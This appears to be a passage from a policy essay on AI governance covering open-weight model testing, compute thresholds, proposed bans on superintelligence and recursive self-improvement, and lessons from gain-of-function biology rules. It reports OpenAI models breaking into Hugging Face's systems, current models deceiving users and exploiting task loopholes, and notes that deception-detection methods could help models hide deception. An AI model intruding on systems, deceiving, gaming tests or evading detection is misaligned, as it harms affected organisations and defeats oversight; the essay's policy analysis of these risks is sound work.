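Removing the exclusion might not change much by itself, because the phrase "state-of-the-art" would leave out many open models, which still trail the best closed ones. In July, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin but could still attack weakly defended networks. A relative threshold rises whenever the leading model improves, so a model that counted as dangerous in June may escape review in December with the same abilities. A fixed ability threshold avoids this problem, although officials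 should raise it if defences improve.

### Does the exemption still stand?

The administration began to reconsider the exemption almost immediately. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the 4 August meeting said they might extend the framework to open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level ability.

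No public text confirms that the change took effect, so the status of the exemption in December 2026 is uncertain. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described the question of which models it covers as still unanswered.

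This uncertainty illustrates the objection to secret standards. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Publishing test questions could let a developer train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed hacking test might teach people to hack. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Mitchell quotes, accepts that the benchmark may need protection but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

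Chilson's distinction seems right. The government could publish which kinds of model it reviews, who decides, how long the review takes and what may follow a bad result, while keeping the test questions private. Independent experts with security clearances could check the questions. Without such steps, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe, because the test was weak or because its developer had political connections. Nolan (2026) reports that critics also worry that officials may be quietly deciding which firms get a head start.

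### Thresholds in European and state law

Laws use cruder thresholds, but the thresholds are public. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law.

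| Rule | Main threshold | Open-weight models | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of August 2026 | State-of-the-art ability and national security risk | Excluded in August; now uncertain | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training calculations | Exempt from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk | Developer must evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
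| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ training calculations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | No general exemption | Large developers must publish their approach to severe risks |

The European exemption is closest to the principle that Amodei and MacCarthy defend. It frees developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues add that the EU's voluntary code of practice puts more weight on pre-release safeguards for open models, because developers cannot easily monitor misuse afterwards. None of these laws requires a company to wait for a government to test and approve its model. They rely mainly on developers to examine their own models. European regulators can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the order could not retrieve copies of weights that had already been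 published.

Thresholds based on computing power become less reliable over time. Amodei points out that distillation needs much less computing than training a model from scratch, so a developer can copy many of a stronger model's abilities and perhaps stay below the threshold. More efficient training can also keep capable models below it. The European Commission can still designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk, so the number is more a starting point than a limit. A capability test would be a better second stage for all of these laws.

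Revenue is an even worse measure. Exempting companies with low revenue spares them the cost of compliance, but a small company can release a dangerous model. MacCarthy describes Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, as a start-up. Amodei mentions start-ups as typical beneficiaries of his exemption, yet under his own principle they should qualify because their models are weak, not because the companies are small.

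### Developers who do not take part

The American framework depends on cooperation, and foreign developers have little reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A rule that required testing only for American models could push users towards untested foreign ones, as could a ban on American weights alone.

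MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market for every model, foreign or domestic. The EU already applies its law to foreign companies that put models on its market. This condition would give regulators some power over a company that gives its weights away, though less than over one that sells a service. Kimi K3's licence requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which suggests that Moonshot cares about its commercial position abroad. The condition would not help against a developer that wanted nothing from Western customers.

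Amodei concludes that testing has to be global and that the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because an engineered epidemic would threaten China too. MacCarthy hoped that talks between the United States and China, due to begin in September, would be a place to start. American secrecy makes such an agreement harder to reach, because China can hardly adopt a standard it isn't allowed to see.

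Until there is an agreement, governments can test foreign models when developers offer them as a service before publishing the weights. Although governments cannot make the developer delay the release, they can warn the people who run vulnerable systems. At most eleven days separated Kimi K3's launch from the planned release of its weights.

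## The case for halting some lines of AI research

A rule requiring tests before release does not cover a model its developer never plans to release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was an internal research prototype of this kind. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own experiment.

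Supporters of a halt conclude that some dangers arise during research, too early for rules on weights and access to prevent them. Their proposals range from preparing for a possible slowdown to an international ban that could last decades. Every proposal needs a way to distinguish the research it would stop from other research, which has proved difficult.

### Why testing might come too late

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for halting some AI research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to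 control it.

Proponents of a halt argue for acting early, partly because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Developers learn of it only after the system exists. A government that acts before then can concentrate on large training runs. If it waits, it also has to control everyone who might run the system, which takes more intrusive monitoring.

Research results may be even harder to contain than weights, because a better training method can fit in a short paper. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today could be matched with 10²² in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary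 progress. If the trend continued, people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers, and governments would have to monitor those computers or give up on preventing it. The MIRI team concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but prefers it to surveillance on that scale.

Automated AI research would make both problems worse. Many researchers worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems take over the design and training of their successors and each generation may build the next one faster. If a laboratory's models improved substantially every week, outside testers would be reporting on models it had already replaced. Alexander's hope that harm will grow slowly enough for governments to react is also least plausible in this case.

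There is some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A doubling is far from a runaway process, and well-specified tasks are probably easier to automate than open-ended research. Still, this is what one would expect to see early in a runaway process.

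How much risk justifies a halt is a matter of judgment. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. These are guesses, but a regulator would not license a power station if experts guessed that it had a 10% chance of causing a disaster. It is harder to show that a particular restriction would reduce the risk. If only cautious developers obey it, their research is lost and others may still build the dangerous system, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on a global agreement.

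### What each proposal would stop

The mildest proposal is a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Developing these tools would not by itself stop any research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

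They turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone and lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI had joined the openness letter only days earlier, but a company can favour publishing weights and still want a way to slow down the work that produces the next model.

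The letter was vague enough to attract people who disagree about how large the danger is. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it too weak and wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop "before automated AI research accelerates out of control". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". The letter also fell well short of a consensus among staff. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces found that about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed, though senior researchers signed at a higher rate.

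MIRI's draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, is at the other extreme. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training two well-known open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the upper limit, so nobody could train their equivalents under the agreement. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence and research that would make compliance harder to verify.

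To enforce this, governments would track AI chips and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect some university departments as well as companies. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The MIRI team thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It admits that the agreement would give up beneficial AI abilities and could give governments powers they might abuse.

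Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Act would apply only in the United States, although it directs the government to seek agreements abroad. Some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees support the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A British bill against superintelligence, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted,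 also has poor prospects because private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

In November, Casar called for a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. In principle, such a ban would leave most AI research alone and stop only the process that supporters of a halt fear most. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Act, but Reason reports that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

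### The Act's definitions, tried on four cases

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence while preparing the bill. In their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar applied the term to AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the version they introduced is narrower, requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

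The bill goes much further in a separate ban on "precursor" traits. Reason quotes the ban as covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits.

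| Case | Superintelligence ban | Precursor ban | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day frontier model | Arguable | Yes, going by the sponsors' own description | If training took 10²⁵ calculations or more |
| Medical research model | No, if it does only medical work | If it could help design a weapon | Only if it is that large |
| University paper on training efficiency | No | No | No |
| Safety experiment on a deceptive model | No, for an ordinary model | Yes | Only if the model is that large |

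Whether a frontier model counts as superintelligent under the main definition depends on whether it must match humans or beat them, and on which humans it is compared with. On the day the summary appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). AGI usually means AI that performs at a human level in every cognitive domain. If Brockman was right, Astra was already superintelligent under the summary, though not necessarily under the bill. The choice of humans also matters because a model could beat the average adult at most tasks but lose to a specialist at each of them.

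There is much less doubt that the precursor ban would cover current models. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers, another trait the bill lists, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the models leading companies are now developing.

Because the bill uses the word "possess", its ban also covers open-weight models well behind the frontier. GLM 5.3 can build working attacks on Firefox, so anyone who had downloaded it might be breaking the law, including a security team that used it only for defence. The bill could therefore prohibit private copies of many capable models, though its sponsors present it as a ban on superintelligence.

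A medical model that only predicts how drugs bind to proteins is far from superintelligent, but if it can design a helpful protein, it may also be able to design a harmful one, which could count as uplift for a biological weapon. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". To protect those breakthroughs, the bill would need either an exemption for medical research or a threshold for unacceptable uplift.

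The university paper falls outside all three provisions because they apply to AI systems, and a paper isn't one. This is good for academic freedom but leaves a gap, because a more efficient training method could let a developer build a stronger model while staying below 10²⁵ calculations. MIRI's agreement would close the gap by restricting such research, but it would also restrict a university that only wanted to make a hospital's model cheaper to train.

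In the safety experiment, researchers train a small model to deceive people to test methods of detecting deception. The model has a listed trait, so the researchers would need an explicit exemption to build or keep it. Under the Act, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, but researchers can hardly learn to remove an ability they are not allowed to study.

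### The critics and the sponsors' replies

Reason objects that the Act would ban systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors reply that harm has already begun. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the Hugging Face break-in and says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The incident shows that a laboratory can lose control of an experiment, but not that it is close to building superintelligence. The better reply is that nobody could repair the harm the sponsors fear most, so a rule that applied only after it occurred would be useless.

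The objection to vague wording is stronger. Many useful abilities "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike those weapons, new AI abilities can emerge unintentionally as models grow, as Alaga and Schuett point out in *Coordinated Pausing*. A developer could risk prison over an ability it had not set out to create, if a court decided that the developer had ignored an obvious risk.

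Some people who fear superintelligence also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged the United States and China to reach an enforceable agreement. Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement, but replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

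The sponsors also point out that the companies had promised to stop if they could not operate safely. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models if they outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar statements in 2025. Sanders's office overstates its case in claiming that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour this. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July incident had forced the company to pause its own training. But OpenAI decided for itself when to pause, and Casar wants to stop leaving that decision to the companies.

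### Purpose, method, result or computing power

A better bill would still have to define the work it forbids. It could do so by purpose, method, result or computing power used.

A ban based on purpose would forbid attempts to build superintelligence. It would spare most researchers, since few have that aim. Several leading companies announce this goal, but they could drop it from their public statements and continue the same experiments, describing them as work on a better coding assistant. Investigators would then have to prove intent from private messages and research plans. The ban would also not cover anyone who creates a dangerous system while trying to do something else.

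A ban based on method is easier to inspect. MIRI's agreement would allow only approved methods, perhaps from a published list, in the medium-sized training runs it permits. Anything new would be forbidden until the authorities approved it, so an inspector would not have to guess what a new algorithm might lead to. But the rule would block a lot of useful research, including new methods that made models safer or easier to understand. A list of forbidden methods would do less damage, but it would miss any method that nobody had thought to include.

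Rules based on results come closest to targeting what people fear. The Act's list of traits is one example, and some limits on virus research work in a similar way. Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses certain research and other developers learn of the failure. This leaves harmless work alone if the tests are good, but the scheme has all the weaknesses of testing. It also acts only once the dangerous model exists, so it does not address MIRI's argument about timing.

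Developers can estimate computing power before training begins, and inspectors can check it by monitoring chips, but it is only loosely related to danger. The draft agreement would have blocked gpt-oss-120B, despite the reassuring results of OpenAI's safety tests. The Act's pause would not have covered it, because the Act's threshold is ten times higher. A limit on training also does not cover improvements from letting a finished model reason for longer.

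RSI is hard to define in any of these ways because it is a matter of degree. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, that OpenAI used a model to cut its serving costs by 20%, and that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. In each case, AI helps build or run AI. A ban on all such uses would forbid ordinary software work, while a ban on AI research with no human involvement would be easy to evade by having someone approve each step without reading it. Anthropic limits customers' use of its models to build rival models, but an RSI ban would have to govern Anthropic's own use of them.

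A narrow ban could instead limit how much computing power AI agents may use to train new models before a qualified person reviews the results. Inspectors could check compliance from computing records, and the ban would not affect most uses of AI in programming. Its effectiveness would still depend on how carefully the reviewers worked, and someone would have to set the limit without knowing how much unsupervised research is dangerous.

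### Safety research that uses the same methods

The same experiment can make AI both safer and more capable. Training a model to do what people ask reduces unwanted behaviour, but it also makes the model more useful for every other purpose, including AI research. Interpretability research may help detect deception, but learning how a model works may also help researchers build a stronger one. Nobody can reliably separate safety research from capabilities research by its methods, and separating them by purpose would give every company a reason to describe its work as safety research.

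AI agents that speed up safety research could help make a pause worthwhile, but the pause might also outlaw them. thezvi quotes a commenter who used to think a slowdown was pointless but was "shocked" by how much agents had sped up the best safety researchers. The commenter now thought that, with that help, six extra months might decide the outcome. But an agent that can speed up safety research can probably speed up other AI research too, so the Act might outlaw it under its first precursor trait.

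Some AI companies hope that AI will eventually do most safety research itself. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous to create. People would also need to trust a system, or at least control it, before they could rely on its work.

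A halt would leave safety researchers plenty to do with existing models, which still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. But some failures may appear only in more capable systems, and researchers could not study those directly. The MIRI team suggests, as one condition for ending the halt, that the safety field have years of success behind it. Rules that blocked useful safety experiments could therefore prolong the restrictions on other research.

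Governments could license safety laboratories to do some of the forbidden work in isolation. Each licence would have to describe the permitted experiments narrowly, or a company could use it to continue its ordinary research. The laboratories would also need rules on what they may publish, because a method for finding deception in a model could help someone else train a model to hide its deception.

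## What limits on biology research have prevented and cost

For more than a decade, the United States has tried to stop dangerous biology experiments without stopping useful related research. It halted these experiments in 2014 and again in 2025, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for some of them. AI has no comparable history of rules on research itself, so biology is the best place to see the benefits and harms of such rules.

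### Gain of function and dual use

In the broadest sense, a gain-of-function experiment gives a living thing any new property. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* mentions pest-resistant crops and microbes that produce human insulin as examples. In policy debates, the term usually means changing a disease-causing microbe, or pathogen, so that it does more harm, spreads more easily or infects new species. Scientists do this to predict how natural strains may evolve and to design vaccines. But the altered pathogen could escape, or someone could use the published method to make it and release it on purpose.

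The two meanings have caused years of confusion. At a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, attributes the dispute to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only research that required special federal review.

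The broader category of "dual-use research of concern" covers research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment. A 2012 policy required extra scrutiny of federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and were likely to have any of seven effects, such as making the pathogen spread more easily. Such a list is easy to apply but goes out of date. In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for research on H5N1 bird flu. Around the same time, China reported deaths from a different strain, H7N9, and HHS had to extend the framework to cover it that August.

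### The funding pause of 2014

The H5N1 framework followed a dispute over two papers about strains that scientists had made transmissible between ferrets. Accidents at federal laboratories led to the funding pause. In 2014, these laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a deliberately enhanced pathogen, but they happened at laboratories that should have had the best safety procedures in the country.

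On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The government specified in its official questions and answers that the pause covered any influenza virus, not only the most dangerous strains. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, which HHS took three years and two months to produce.

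According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, NIH director Francis Collins told The New York Times that the pause affected 21 projects already under way. Ten of these, on flu or MERS, later received exemptions.

Epstein explains that the head of a funding agency could waive the pause only for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". A risky project could meet that test, and a safe one that could wait would fail it, so the exemptions do not show that about half of the paused work was harmless.

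The fate of the other 11 projects is less clear. After HHS ended its pause in December 2017, two frozen projects went through the new review, and HHS approved both with changes intended to raise the benefits and reduce the risks. That leaves nine, by Collins's count. Some probably fell outside the new definition, which covered less research than the pause, and scientists may have redesigned or dropped others. Without an account of each project, nobody can say how much useful research the pause ended.

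### Review instead of a pause

The 2017 rules applied to enhanced pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A review panel above the funding agency had to judge any proposal to create one against eight criteria. One required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the eight. Studying a pathogen that would never arise outside the laboratory offers little protection, and the research becomes the main way it could cause an outbreak.

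Another criterion was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter controls, argued that scientists could always meet this test by asking whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Only the dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty, but the answer is not very useful because every natural strain is different.

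HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two in 2018, funded the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth in 2024. The small number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. Epstein contrasts it with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If that doesn't explain the gap, the rules were missing most of the research they were meant to cover.

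In May 2024, the White House replaced these rules with a broader policy. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, and removed exemptions for developing vaccines and for monitoring pathogens in the wild. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, a change Epstein finds difficult to explain. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and that scientists worried about impeding useful virus research were also largely optimistic. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required a new one.

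### The order of 2025 and the ban of 2026

The order applied to research that could have significant consequences for society and that aimed for or produced any of seven outcomes. These included making an infectious agent more harmful, changing which species it infects and giving it resistance to useful drugs. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH announced that it would end support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Unlike in 2014, it would not consider requests for exceptions.

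NIH's notice did not give the number of suspended awards. Based on press reports, Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025) put it at more than 40. The group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis (TB), counted at least 22 awards on TB. A letter from NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

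NIH had flagged 12 of the TB awards under the clause on drug resistance. According to the group, most of the suspended TB studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Others aimed to weaken it. TB kills more people than any other single infection, about 1.3 million a year, and doctors need to know how it resists drugs. The group advocates for this research, but its description is specific enough to suggest that the clause applied to studies very different from any that could start a pandemic.

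NIH's own experts seem to have agreed. The group cites a Washington Post report that Memoli overrode them to add nearly a dozen TB studies they had judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's reply, which says that NIH had asked staff to list every project that might fall under the definition, but they had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered a temporary pause of the full list, leaving final decisions until the new policy was ready.

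The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) more than a year later, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by much the same seven outcomes as the order, without a list of pathogens. Research that only might produce such an outcome can receive funding if an independent body concludes that it does not meet the definition. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

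Under the 2017 rules, reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risk. The new reviewers mainly decide whether an experiment belongs to the forbidden class. But a footnote requires them to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so an experiment's benefits can affect whether it counts as dangerous. As a result, two careful panels could easily disagree about the same TB study.

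ASPR, the government's biodefence agency, describes the result as "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But Lipsitch told Science that agencies could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who welcomed the 2024 policy, thinks this one is meant to chill all kinds of research on infectious disease.

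The new policy did not immediately lift the suspensions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, said that everything the agency had flagged would stay paused until it had its own guidance and the review body existed. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body. For the guidance, it allowed 120 days in one place (until 17 November) and 180 days in another (until January 2027). It is uncertain whether any of the projects had restarted by early December.

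### Counting costs and benefits

Most of the evidence on costs is testimony. During the first pause, the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka used a system without live virus to study mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells. When the pause ended, he told CIDRAP that he would propose testing the same mutations in viruses. The pause had delayed part of his work, but he had still learned something by a safer method. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work was in limbo and that justifying it took a lot of time. He also said that nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field.

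The warnings about the 2025 suspensions are stronger but no more precise. The American Society for Microbiology led a letter arguing that the suspensions made it harder to develop treatments and diagnostic tests. Treatment Action Group warned of threatened jobs and lost money at universities in ten states. These fears are reasonable, but they do not establish how many months any vaccine was delayed or how many people gave up infectious disease research because of the rules.

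Researchers could estimate those losses by tracking staff, publications and later grants at the suspended laboratories and at similar ones that kept their funding. The first pause affected too few projects for a reliable comparison. The 2025 suspensions are a better case, but NIH has also cut other research funding, and the effects would be hard to separate.

The benefits of these limits cannot be measured, because no one can observe an epidemic that a rule prevented. The advisory board that helped write the 2017 rules commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the firm that produced the assessment, then called for more basic research on how laboratory accidents happen.

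Waiting for more experience would not help much in judging how risky such projects are. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first pause stopped 11 projects for three years, and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. The pause would then have saved 33,000 lives on average. If the chance was really 1 in 10 million per year, the pause would have saved 33. Under either assumption, the projects would have had a more than 99.6% chance of causing no pandemic, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about which assumption is right.

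Epstein finds no definitive evidence that Covid-19 came from either a market or a laboratory, and NIH maintains that the viruses in the Wuhan project it funded were too different to have produced the pandemic virus. Even proof of a laboratory origin would not show how many other accidents American rules had prevented.

### Did review correct the mistakes?

| Rule | Way to continue | Known result |
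|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Waiver for urgent need | 21 projects affected, 10 exempted |
| 2017 HHS review | Approval under eight criteria | Two approved with changes, one funded in part, one rejected |
| 2025 order at NIH | No exceptions | More than 40 awards suspended; flagged work still paused in July 2026 |

Critics of broad rules can read this record as proof that such rules restrict too much research. Officials had to let nearly half the projects they stopped in 2014 resume, and in 2025 they suspended studies of drug-resistant TB under a rule against dangerous pathogens. Scientists lose time even when they eventually get an exemption, and some may avoid a subject if they expect trouble.

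Supporters of oversight can reply that a first definition will inevitably be too broad, and that exemptions show the system can be corrected. Their best evidence is HHS's later decisions. Reviewers changed two projects and let them continue, and they separated the acceptable parts of another from the rest, which a simple ban or approval would not have allowed.

Both readings are partly true, but the second depends on a working review process. Agency heads could grant waivers from the start in 2014, but in 2025 NIH stopped the work first, refused exceptions and disregarded how its own experts had sorted it. That left no way to correct an overbroad definition for at least a year. A laboratory that pays its staff from a suspended grant may lose them in that time, and a later exemption would not restore them.

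HHS could improve the four proposals it reviewed, but it never saw any that scientists or funders had wrongly classified as harmless. To catch such mistakes, the 2026 policy lets the new body audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

All of these rules depend on public funding. Epstein points out that the executive branch cannot control privately funded research unless a statute authorizes it. The 2026 policy leaves private research to a working group, except that institutions with federal life sciences funding must report any risky work funded by other sources. Companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a similar rule would mainly affect universities, which are the least likely to train a dangerous model. To reach the companies, Congress could pass a law, or the government could attach conditions to its AI contracts, which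 a company could decline.

Biology regulators can also list pathogens by name, inspect laboratories, and require stronger containment for more dangerous work. AI has no agreed list of dangerous systems, though this may matter less now that American biology policy has itself moved from listing pathogens to regulating research by its outcomes. But the TB suspensions show that outcome-based rules can restrict useful research. A clause on drug resistance covered researchers trying to overcome it, much as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover safety researchers who study deception.

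The biology rules have better wording for uncertain results than the Act's "could lead to". The 2024 and 2026 policies count an outcome only if relevant experts would expect it to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood", and exclude outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Legislators writing AI laws could copy this wording, although experts disagree far more about what AI systems will do than about what a mutation does to a flu virus.

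Funders can also set a stopping point before an experiment begins. NIH decided that its Wuhan grant did not need special review, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. A grant for AI safety research could require a similar stop if a model exceeded a set score on a hacking test. Such a condition works only if the measurement is accurate and the researchers report the result.

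The 2026 policy is cautious about restricting research where AI and biology already overlap. Purely computational research, including the use of AI to design new pathogens, stays outside the funding ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The exemption spares a great deal of harmless modelling, but a researcher can send a finished design to a laboratory that no American funder controls. A rule on the design stage would have to apply to the model, its users or the biological data used to train it.

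AI regulators would also have much less time. Biology's new review body has 90 days to review an ordinary case, about as long as open-weight models now take to catch up with the best closed ones. Expedited reviews take 30 days but are only available for emergencies and critical national security work. If an AI agency ordered a halt before it had appointed any reviewers, as happened in biology in 2025, safety researchers could still be waiting for permission when the models they wanted to study became obsolete.

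## Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed from a model and the rest kept

If developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it, governments would have much less reason to restrict its weights. Anyone could still download and alter the model, but an attacker would find little of use in it. Researchers and companies have tried this with biology and hacking, and the results are mixed in both fields but clearly better in biology.

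### Refusal, unlearning, filtering and modules

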